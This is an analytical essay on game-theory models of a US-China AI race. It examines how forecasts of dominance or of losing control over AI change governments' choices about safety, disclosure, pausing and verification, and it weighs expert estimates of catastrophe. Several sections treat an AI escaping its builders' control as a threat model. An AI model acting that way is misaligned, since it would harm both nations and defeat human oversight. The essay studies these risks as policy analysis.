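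An experiment with people also casts some doubt on the idea that competitors who fall behind ease off. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose repeatedly between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Unsafe moves paid more but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

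Players who were behind chose unsafe moves more often than players who were ahead. They were also much more likely to choose an unsafe move after their opponent had just made one. The effect of position was statistically fragile, and it came from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han ran after the data did not support their preregistered hypotheses. All players could see their opponent's position, so the experiment can't show whether hiding it would have led them to choose more safely. Each player also bore only their own risk, whereas in the models a disaster hurts everyone.

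Evidence from AI companies is mixed. In a plain-language summary of their article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager note that leading AI laboratories publish results on capabilities and still invest heavily in safety research, which the model of Armstrong and colleagues would not predict. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks the same companies are cutting corners. He points out that companies now report days or weeks of outside testing before a release, whereas some used to hold models back for many months. He acknowledges that better testing methods explain part of the change.

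### What a dominance forecast does to disclosure

Decisiveness is how reliably a small lead wins the race, whereas a decisive strategic advantage is what the winner gets. A forecast could predict an enormous prize but low decisiveness, if the prize goes to whichever side has the luckier breakthrough. Aschenbrenner instead predicts that progress will feed on itself and that a lead of a few months could decide the race. Anyone who believes this should expect both high decisiveness and high enmity, since losing would mean subjugation.

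The formula for level rivals shows how the two beliefs combine. Suppose two governments put enmity at 0.5 and decisiveness at 4. Each then chooses total safety, since 2/(4 × 0.5) = 1. Now suppose a forecast changes their beliefs but not the technology. If it persuades them that the loser will be at the winner's mercy, their estimate of enmity rises to 0.9 and their safety level falls to 56%. If it also persuades them that a small lead will decide the race, their estimate of decisiveness rises to 10 and their safety level falls to 22%.

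Governments' beliefs about how decisive the prize is also change the effect of publishing the rivals' positions. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' example, publishing them makes the race safer if governments put decisiveness at 4, but riskier if they put it at 10. A forecasting effort that announced both a decisive prize and a close race would therefore reveal the rivals' positions to the governments most likely to respond by taking more risks.

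Better forecasts can also raise decisiveness directly by removing uncertainty about how research turns into results. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret the development of the atomic bomb this way. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much extra effort would achieve. By 1942 American planners had a good idea of how much longer the bomb would take, and spending on the project rose to 0.4% of American GDP in 1944. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which would explain much of the spending even if decisiveness had not changed.

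The article assumes that both states agree on how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a state may cut corners if it thinks its rival believes the race is highly decisive, even if it believes the race is not, much as the sceptic in the RAND model joins a race that it thinks pointless. They also warn against "giving in to the hype" about rapid and certain progress. That warning applies to unfounded forecasts. If small leads really will be decisive, the danger is real and a government would gain nothing by ignoring it.

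### The case that ambiguity is worse

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues that the period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous. In this "pre-AGI zone", governments can't tell how advanced their rivals are or what they intend, so they assume the worst, arm, and may even strike early. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow were deeply uncertain about each other and crises broke out in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She recommends moving faster and more openly, with moderate transparency through published evaluations and visible signs of computing power. She does not expect countries to open their models or admit intrusive inspectors.

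The model of Armstrong and colleagues contradicts Kreps's argument when enmity is high, because not knowing a rival's position is then safer than knowing it. But the two arguments concern different disasters. Kreps fears a war that starts from a misreading, while Armstrong and colleagues study accidents caused by cutting corners and do not model war. Openness could make war less likely and accidents more likely.

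The version with decisiveness gives Kreps more support if decisiveness and enmity are low, and her essay partly supplies those conditions. She expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years. In a race that far from its end, nobody knows which investments will pay off, so decisiveness is low and public knowledge is the safer choice. She also wants countries to treat AGI as shared infrastructure instead of a secret weapon for whoever gets there first, which amounts to low enmity. A dominance forecast contradicts both conditions because it describes a short race for such a weapon.

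Kreps's call for speed conflicts with her call for openness. Faster progress brings the end of the race nearer and makes its course more predictable, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that disclosure becomes dangerous at this late stage. Kreps acknowledges that a state that opens up while its rival stays secret may lose ground, and that China might prefer secrecy for this reason. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that racing itself encourages secrecy.

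### Knowledge as a way to enforce restraint

In the models of Armstrong et al. and Emery-Xu et al., each side chooses only once. Over a longer period, a state that knows what its rival is doing can also respond to it, which is an argument for openness that Kreps doesn't discuss. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. Risk arises when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety. The firms can "pace" by advancing no faster than safety, and each will do so if it expects the other to respond to cheating by racing.

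The agreement weakens when firms can hide new models before releasing them. A firm that cheats builds a lead equal to the delay multiplied by the difference between its top speed and the speed of safety research. If safety advances at 60% of the firm's top speed and the delay is half a year, the firm gains 0.2 years of full-speed progress before anyone notices. When the risk of disaster is low, firms race even if every model becomes public almost at once. When the risk is moderate, they can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough, and when it is high enough, they can do so however long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside firms to shorten the delay, and think their results might apply to the United States and China.

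Detecting a rival's decision to stop more quickly can make a race harder to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that must decide when to stop for good and that suspect their rival may be of a type that never stops. If each firm learns of the other's decision very slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. But at a middling level of trust, quicker news tempts each firm to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself. An equilibrium in which both stop immediately can disappear as detection improves and return only when detection becomes very fast.

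Governments that want an enforceable limit therefore need to see a rival's conduct, even if seeing its position tempts them to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues note that keeping capabilities secret can prevent teams from building the trust an agreement requires. An inspector could hide the gap between two countries below an agreed ceiling by reporting only whether each was keeping to it. But if both had reached the ceiling, they would learn from the reports that they were level, and level rivals would have the strongest reason to cut corners if the agreement broke down.

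## When would a trusted forecast of losing control make rivals stop?

A forecast of dominance sets rivals against each other because one side's advantage is the other's disadvantage. A forecast of lost control points to a shared danger, since an AI that escaped its builders in either the United States or China would threaten both countries. A government that believes this has a reason to hold back even if it is sure that its rival will never build such an AI. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the government thinks an escape is, and on how it weighs the catastrophe against the advantage it could gain.

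### Where building alone stops paying

Count the outcome in which both states hold back as 0. Winning is worth *W* more than that and a catastrophe *D* less, and *p* is the probability that the winner's AI escapes control. A state that builds while its rival holds back can expect

(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*

Building alone beats holding back when this is above 0, which is when *p* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the crossover value of *p* is 50%. It falls to 10% if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The condition in the RAND model compared the winner's advantage with a fixed harm, but here a forecast can change a government's choice by changing *p* alone.

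Advocates of racing often stress how terrible it would be to lose. Call that cost *L*. It does not appear in the crossover, because a state cannot lose to a rival that isn't building. It matters once the rival might be. If both build, each has an even chance of winning and expects (1 − *p*)(*W* − *L*)/2 − *pD*. If a state holds back while its rival builds, it expects −(1 − *p*)*L* − *pD*. The risk of catastrophe is the same in both cases, so the gain from matching the rival is

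(1 − *p*)(*W* + *L*)/2

This is positive unless catastrophe is certain, so below the crossover each state does better by building, whatever its rival does. Above the crossover, each state prefers to match its rival's choice. The game is then a trust dilemma, assuming that losing is at least as bad as winning is good, so that neither state prefers a mutual race to mutual restraint.

The confidence *q* that a state needs in its rival is the gain from matching a builder, divided by the sum of that gain and the expected loss from building alone. Take *W* = 10, *L* = 10 and *D* = 90:

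| Chance that the AI escapes control | Value of building alone | Confidence needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | no level is enough |
| 10% | 0 | 100% |
| 15% | −5 | 63% |
| 20% | −10 | 44% |
| 30% | −20 | 26% |
| 50% | −40 | 11% |

A forecast just above the crossover makes restraint possible but fragile. At a 15% risk of losing control, a government will still build if it sees only an even chance that its rival will hold back. Fear of defeat makes restraint harder. If leaders regard losing as no better than catastrophe, so that *L* is also 90, then at a 20% risk the confidence they need that their rival will hold back rises from 44% to 80%.

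Both governments also have to believe the forecast. Suppose Beijing puts *p* at 30% and Washington puts it at 5%, with the other values as before. Washington builds regardless of what Beijing does, and Beijing knows this, so it builds too. So one government's trust in a loss-of-control forecast can't prevent a race, even though its trust in a dominance forecast could start one.

There is an exception if a second project adds enough to the danger. With *p* at 20%, a state loses 26 on average if it holds back while its rival builds, and 90 times the chance of catastrophe if both build. If joining in would raise that chance from 20% to more than about 29%, the state does better to stay out, even if it has no confidence that its rival will stop.

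### Premises that undermine the race

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI would give a decisive military advantage, as the racers assume, then losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control.

A decisive AI advantage would make losing control worse almost by definition, since a system that could overwhelm the armed forces of any great power would endanger its own country if nobody controlled it. It may also make losing control more likely. A lead is decisive only if capabilities jump so fast that rivals cannot catch up, because slower gains would spread across borders and give rivals time to steal the technology or interfere. Such a jump, which might come from AI systems that automate AI research, would leave very little time to invent new methods of control, and the old ones might fail on much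 stronger systems. A race would also draw money and researchers away from work on control.

Anyone who says that the prize is enormous because progress will be explosive should therefore raise *p* and *D* along with *W*. But the argument doesn't establish how much to raise them. A racer could accept all of it and still think that *p* has risen only from 1% to 4%, which is below the crossover if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

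Their remaining objection reduces *W*. The few people who controlled a superintelligence, whether in a company or a security agency, would have the same decisive advantage over their own compatriots, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Haste and secrecy would leave the public little chance to prevent this. The objection should matter to an American legislator, but less to a leader who expects to be one of the few or to a government that already concentrates power at the top.

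The payoff table in *The Manhattan Trap* gives the trust dilemma set out earlier, with its threshold of one-ninth, only if the column player's payoff is listed first. The cell where the row player cooperates and the column player defects reads "2, 0". If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, a state that held back against a racing rival would get 2, compared with 1 for racing too, so neither state would need to trust the other. But the paper's text says that a state facing a racing rival should race.

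The one-ninth threshold depends heavily on the payoff for a state left behind. The table sets it at 0, only slightly less than the 1 for a mutual race, yet Katzke and Futerman count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, equal to human extinction. If that payoff were −10, the required confidence would be 11/19, or about 58%. They are right that states need less trust when a mutual race is much worse than mutual restraint, but the required trust rises as being left behind gets worse.

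### The same advice from weaker premises

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, also advises against racing. Its three risks are a rival overtaking the United States, the race setting off a war, and humanity losing control of AI. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to underestimate the danger of losing control because they will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. On this view a trusted forecast could change a great deal, whereas Katzke and Futerman assume that governments know the stakes from the start.

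Rendall and colleagues also point to the "unilateralist's curse". When several actors judge separately whether a step is safe, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose five developers could each build superintelligence, the true danger is above the crossover, and each independently has a 20% chance of judging it to be below. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If all five relied on one shared forecast with the same error rate, the chance would be 20%, but all five would go ahead if the forecast were wrong.

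They are doubtful about limits on AI capabilities, partly because better algorithms should eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in joint safety research, since no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, for much the same reason.

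In the crossover model, better safety methods can turn mutual restraint into a race. With the values in the table above and *p* at 20%, mutual restraint is possible and worth 0 to each side, while each side expects to lose 18 in a race. If research cuts *p* to 5%, each state gains by building alone, so both race and each expects to lose 4.5. That is much better than a race at 20% but worse than the restraint that was possible before. Sharing the research is clearly worthwhile if the race would have happened anyway, but if a treaty was close, it could remove the reason for signing.

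### How likely do experts think it is?

Individual estimates range from almost 0 to almost 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun at below 0.01%, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20% and Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Hendrycks at above 80% and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. It warns that definitions vary, with some people meaning extinction and others permanent disempowerment.

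The organisation AI Impacts has asked a much larger group the same question over several years. As *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes it, the question is how likely progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or to an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. Among the 1,321 researchers who answered in the 2023 survey, the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

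AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, the median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the crossover is 10%, and about half of the researchers are at or above it. If a catastrophe is three times as bad, the crossover is 25%, and about a quarter are.

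The crossover formula also shows how much worse than winning is good a catastrophe has to be, at each estimate, before building alone stops paying:

| Estimate | Whose estimate | Catastrophe must be worse by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | LeCun (upper limit) | 9,999 |
| 5% | Median researcher, 2023 | 19 |
| 10% | Median researcher, December 2024 | 9 |
| 18.3% | Mean of researchers, December 2024 | 4.5 |
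| 50% | An even chance | 1 |

Someone who counts the loss of every future generation in D may easily accept even the first factor, but a cabinet thinking about the next ten years may not.

These figures don't measure *p* exactly. AI Impacts asked for the overall chance of catastrophe, which includes futures where nobody builds anything dangerous. A researcher who answers 10%, and sees a 50% chance that anyone ever builds an AI capable of causing such a catastrophe, must think the danger is 20% if someone does. The answers also don't separate careful projects from hurried ones, the difference that matters most in a race.

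The sample has weaknesses. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues, and about 10% responded. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how an earlier round framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts defends its approach in its *FAQ*, which attributes doubts about the method's robustness to misunderstandings.

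The same survey asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. According to Portfolio, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. Only about a third favoured slowing down, although the group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 10%. Some may expect the benefits to outweigh a risk of that size, and others may doubt that slowing down would reduce it. Either way, convincing officials of a particular risk estimate would not necessarily persuade them to stop.

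The public estimates of 2026 are higher, though they come from people who chose to speak. They followed the September resignation of Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, who warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Hinton called 10% within a decade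 a not unreasonable estimate, but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans and Explain*, 2026).

Professional forecasters in an earlier tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a lower chance of extinction from AI this century, near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. At 3%, building alone stops being worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about 32 times as bad as winning is good.

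Estimates of AI "catastrophe" in a looser sense are much higher than *p* and easy to confuse with it. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. In the MIT study that IDM reports, catastrophes included losses above $100 billion or large-scale damage to privacy. Such events could happen even if operators kept control of every AI system, and a government might expect them to hurt its rival more.

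### Vague warnings and clear ones

Experts disagree about where the danger starts as well as how large it is, and experiments on climate cooperation suggest that disagreement about where it starts may matter more. In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg put people in groups of ten and gave them money that they could keep or contribute to a common effort. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. Players could announce targets and make pledges, but these weren't binding.

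Most groups reached the threshold when players knew where it was. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When players were uncertain where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed, although they still pledged to aim for a common target.

A simplified version shows why. Suppose ten players each lose 15 euros unless they contribute 100 euros between them. If the others have contributed 90, the last player gains by giving 10 to avoid losing 15. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150. Each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That saves the group 1.50 euros on average but the giver only 15 cents, so nobody gives. Making the threshold uncertain therefore turns a trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma.

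In this example, giving becomes worthwhile again when the range of possible thresholds is narrower than 15 euros, because one more euro then saves the giver more than it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) found such a dividing line in a second set of experiments, reported in *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Groups often avoided disaster when the range was narrow and almost always failed when it was wide, so a modest reduction in uncertainty may achieve nothing unless it narrows the range past that line.

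A vague warning, such as "superintelligence might escape human control", implies that a limit exists but doesn't identify which training run or new ability would cross it. Each government can then reason that its own next step adds only slightly to the danger and brings it the whole benefit of that step. A forecast that named a recognisable line, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human review, would give rivals something to coordinate on even if they disagreed about the size of *p*.

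These experiments are only a loose analogy for an AI race. With two states instead of ten players, each gets a larger share of the benefit of restraint, so cooperation should survive more uncertainty. But no player in the experiments could gain power over the others by refusing to contribute, which is the main temptation in an AI race. A clear line also encourages states to go right up to it, so a precise but mistaken forecast could leave them with no margin for error.

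### Why restraint still needs verification

Above the crossover, a government that trusts its rival gains nothing by cheating. But it still has to find out whether the rival is holding back and really believes the forecast. Official expressions of alarm are weak evidence, because a government that intended to race would also want its rival to stop. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic promise could change the payoffs when a state's survival is at stake. Verification raises *q* without changing the payoffs. It shows each government what the other is doing and makes it likely that each would notice cheating in time to respond.

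Inspections also carry a risk for the state being inspected. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman draw on, attributes the scarcity of arms treaties to this risk. Monitoring must reveal enough of a state's arms programme to prove that it is complying, but the same access may show a rival where the state is weak. If the inspections needed for a trusted agreement would reveal too much, the state may prefer an arms race.

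A higher forecast risk of losing control eases this trade-off, because states will accept more intrusion and inspectors can satisfy both sides while seeing less. A race gives each state an expected loss of *pD*, so that is the largest loss from exposed secrets it would accept to avoid one. With the values used above, raising the forecast risk from 12% to 30% raises that limit from 10.8 to 27 and lowers the confidence each state needs in its rival from 81% to 26%.

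Whether AI allows even this much monitoring is disputed. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses look alike and both are spread through the economy. An inspector could easily miss a military programme disguised as a commercial one, and could hardly look for it without seeing industrial secrets.

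Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general but think superintelligence is an exception. Building it would require the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and no economy will depend on it until somebody builds it. States could keep the computers that train the most advanced systems separate from those that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

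The exception is narrow because companies sell the same general-purpose models that they hope to develop into superintelligence, so an inspector can't easily tell a forbidden project from a permitted product. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that inspection would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is hard to count, unlike aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

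Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military systems distinctive hardware or other markers, so that outsiders could tell them apart from civilian systems. This would help governments limit AI weapons. It would do less to prevent a loss of control, because a system that escaped from a civilian laboratory would be just as dangerous as one from a military laboratory.

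## What happens when both forecasts are believed at once?

A government that looks closely at AI may come to believe both forecasts, as Aschenbrenner expects. In the crossover model, *W* and *p* then rise together, and whether restraint lasts depends on which rises further.

### How much trust restraint needs

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same payoffs as the crossover model but assumes that the winner takes whatever it gains from the loser, so losing is exactly as bad as winning is good. The post calculates only the crossover, but its payoffs also determine the confidence each state needs above that point.

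That confidence is the gain from matching a rival that builds, divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from building alone. With these payoffs the gain is (1 − *p*)*W* and the sum is *pD*, so a state should hold back when

*q* ≥ *W*(1 − *p*)/(*pD*)

With a catastrophe worth a loss of 9, the formula gives these levels of confidence:

| Chance that the AI escapes control | Confidence needed if winning is worth 1 | Confidence needed if winning is worth 2 |
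|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | no level is enough |
| 20% | 44% | 89% |
| 30% | 26% | 52% |
| 50% | 11% | 22% |

If the value of winning doubles, a government must be twice as confident that its rival will hold back before it will hold back itself. Suppose a government knows nothing about its rival and gives it even odds of holding back. If the risk of losing control is 20%, the government will hold back when winning is worth 1 and build when winning is worth 2.

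In the formula, the confidence needed stays the same if the odds of losing control, *p*/(1 − *p*), grow in proportion to the prize, *W*. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4. If a dominance forecast doubles *W*, the odds have to rise to 1 to 2, a risk of 33%, to offset it. If it multiplies *W* by ten, the risk has to reach 71%. Raising *D* in the same proportion as *W* would also offset the larger prize, so it matters whether Katzke and Futerman are right that a decisive AI would also be worse to lose control of.

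The LessWrong post answers Hunter Ash, an opponent of the AI safety movement, who argues that a nuclear-style standoff can't work for AI. He says a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but on the safety movement's own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as using it, so nobody can retaliate against a rival that finishes in secret. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the chance of catastrophe is "well north of 50%". The post replies that 10% is enough if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and adds that Elon Musk and Amodei have both given estimates of 10% or more.

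The post is right that the game changes type at 10%, but at exactly 10% a state should hold back only if it is certain that its rival will too. Ash's worry about secret projects is about *q*, the chance that the rival holds back. Solving the formula for *p* shows that a state should hold back when *p* is at least *W*/(*W* + *qD*), so doubt about the rival reduces the weight a state should give to the catastrophe. The threshold rises from 10% to 18% if the rival has even odds of holding back, and to 31% if the chance is one in four. Ash's 50% would be correct for a government that gives its rival even odds of holding back and thinks a catastrophe is only twice as bad as winning is good.

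A dominance forecast can also make losing look worse, which affects restraint differently from making winning look better. Suppose *W* stays at 1 and *p* at 20%, but the loss from losing rises from 1 to 3. Matching a rival that builds is now worth 0.8 × (1 + 3)/2 = 1.6, and building alone still lowers the payoff by 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The confidence needed for restraint rises from 44% to 1.6/2.6, or 62%, while the crossover stays at 10%. If winning is worth 2 and the loss from losing is 2, the gap between winning and losing is still 4, but the confidence needed is 89% and the crossover moves to 18%. The same gap is therefore less harmful when it comes from fear of losing, because a government that mainly fears losing would be glad if nobody built, while one that mainly wants to win still wants to build when its rival has stopped.

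*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that racing is the only rational strategy, even when the risk is existential, if everyone shares the catastrophe and the winner takes nearly everything. The formula gives the same answer when *q*, the chance that the rival will stop, is close to zero. If there is any real chance that the rival will stop, the danger affects the decision again.

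### A pause that somebody still wins

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Edward Roussel and colleagues, is a fuller attempt to combine the two forecasts. It argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe.

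Two states each choose between racing and pausing. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 1 − *a*, where *a* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. When *a* is 1, the loser gets nothing. In a catastrophe, each state loses *C*. A state that pauses and wins has no accidents, but a state that races and wins loses control with probability *r*, which Roussel and colleagues set at 15%. Racing makes a state faster, and how much this improves its chances of winning depends on *σ*, which they call technological uncertainty.

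Let *z* be the rival's chance of winning if both states choose the same policy. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ *za*(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*))/*r* − 1

and does best to pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ *za*(1 − *r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1)/*r* − 1

Take equal rivals, so that *z* is one half, and a full winner's advantage. If both pause, each can expect 0.5. At a *σ* of 0.1, a state that races alone wins 82% of the time, so racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). That drops below 0.5 once *C* passes 1.59. At a *σ* of 0.2, racing alone wins only 68% of the time, and a *C* of 0.76 is enough to deter it. The two formulas give the following ranges for equal rivals:

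| *σ* | Winner's advantage | Only mutual racing is stable | Both are stable | Only mutual pausing is stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | *C* below 0.76 | 0.76 to 2.16 | above 2.16 |
| 0.1 | 1 | *C* below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | above 8.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | *C* below 0.81 | 0.81 to 5.91 | above 5.91 |

Roussel and colleagues call these three situations Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Trust is the trust dilemma described earlier, and most of the additional cases where a pause is possible fall under it.

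The remaining world, Subversion, appears only when one state is well ahead. Suppose *σ* is 0.1, *C* is 2, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both chose the same policy. If the laggard races while the leader pauses, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%, which is worth the risk. The leader still does better by pausing, because it keeps a 62% chance of winning and its own AI would be safe. Equal rivals with the same *C* would be in the Trust world and could both pause.

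Roussel and colleagues read *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty that it is possible encourages racing. Their equations don't support that reading. *σ* affects only each state's odds of winning, and one of them always wins. It is the inverse of the decisiveness that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, so lowering *σ* from 0.2 to 0.1 raises decisiveness from 5 to 10. The threshold then rises from 0.76 to 1.59 because effort decides the race more reliably, whatever the states think about feasibility.

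Doubt about whether superintelligence is feasible would not change the thresholds in this model. If superintelligence is impossible, nobody wins or loses control, whichever policy each state chose, so that possibility adds the same amount to the value of racing and the value of pausing. Doubt could still discourage racing by making expensive data centres look like a waste of money, but the model leaves out the cost of racing. In this model, then, a forecast that superintelligence is achievable would not upset a pause, but a forecast that a small lead would settle the race could.

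A dominance forecast like Aschenbrenner's contains this second claim as well as a large prize, so it works against a pause in three ways. It raises the advantage *a*, lowers *σ*, and reduces *C*, which measures the catastrophe in units of a safe win. Raising *a* from 0.7 to 1 and lowering *σ* from 0.2 to 0.1 moves the threshold from 0.23 to 1.59. If the prize also doubles, *C* falls from 2 to 1, which is below the new threshold, and a pause that was comfortably stable becomes impossible.

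A forecast of losing control helps less than one might expect, because in the model riskier racing is also faster. Raising *r* from 15% to 30%, with a full advantage and a *σ* of 0.1, lowers the threshold from 1.59 to 0.58. If the added risk had brought no added speed, the threshold would have fallen to 0.29. Officials who hear that cutting corners is dangerous may reasonably infer that it is also faster.

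In this model, a pause is a slow, careful race that one state still wins, leaving the other dominated. This makes a pause easier to accept, since each of two equal rivals keeps an even chance of winning safely. A moratorium that stopped development altogether would remove that chance, so a government that wanted to win would have to fear catastrophe more to sign one. The model also excludes disagreement about *C*, which Roussel and colleagues treat as an objective cost known to both sides. They leave each government's beliefs about *C*, and about the other's beliefs, to later work.

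They argue that the perceived harm of a catastrophe is rising, and cite polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. Most of the polls are of Americans, and none shows how US or Chinese leaders weigh the risk of a catastrophe against winning the race.

### Risks that build up

In all these models each state chooses once. Root starts with such a game between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would give the highest economic growth but both sides sabotage each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the option of striking first. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable, even repeated play, which often helps cooperation in game theory. Cooperation on nonproliferation could become worthwhile only when he adds dangers that accumulate, such as misuse, misaligned systems and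 the spread of the technology to others.

Risk that accumulates over several years can change a government's decision. Suppose a race will take four years, each year brings a 3% chance of losing control, and catastrophe is again nine times as bad as winning is good. A government that looks only at the coming year sees a risk far below the 10% crossover, so it would continue every year. Over all four years the risk is about 11.5%, so a forecast of the total could justify stopping at the start.

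By the same arithmetic, a government that has kept going for three years does best to finish, because only 3% of risk remains and the whole prize is still ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* similarly finds that verifying AGI research slows the race during development but brings instability in the final "breakout" stage. However, if the danger grows with the systems' abilities, as loss-of-control forecasts imply, most of it comes in the last year, and a government that believes this has more reason to stop as it nears the end.

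Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model shows which part of a dominance forecast is harmful when rivals can observe and respond to each other. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own progress and shrink at rate *β* with its rival's. Safety research advances at a fraction *g* of a firm's top speed, and disaster occurs at rate *λ* while capability is ahead of safety. Pacing can hold if *λ* is at least (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and racing can hold if *λ* is at most (1 − *g*)*α*.

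With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1, so at a *λ* of 0.9 the firms could settle into either racing or pacing. If a forecast doubles both *α* and *β*, progress is worth more to the firm that makes it and harms the other firm more. The limits become 1 and 2, both above 0.9, so only racing remains. If the forecast raises only *β*, to 1.5, the lower limit falls to 0.25 and pacing becomes easier to sustain, because each firm's progress cancels more of the other's and the two gain less from racing together.

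This result differs from that of the one-shot formula, where a worse fate for the loser raised the confidence each side needed. In that formula, a state that held back against a racing rival lost, whereas in this model the firm that paces can speed up as soon as it sees that its rival has. It is doubtful that states could respond as quickly as the firms in the model, particularly if one of them hides its best systems.

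### What forecasters could do

Governments form their views of *W* and *p* partly from published forecasts, so forecasters could choose to keep quiet about dominance. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as the risk that true information will cause harm or help somebody to cause it. One example is an "attention hazard", where pointing to an idea that is already public makes people more likely to act on it. A forecast of decisive advantage fits this well, since the idea is in print but not every cabinet has acted on it.

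If it worked, silence would leave *W* at whatever each government already believes. But Bostrom warns that someone who discovers an attempt to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. Suppose officials think AI is as likely as not to bring dominance, and that there is an even chance the forecasters studied the question. They also know the forecasters would publish only a reassuring answer. If they hear nothing, they should raise their estimate of the chance of dominance from 50% to 67%. If they are sure the forecasters did the study, they should conclude from the silence that AI would bring dominance.

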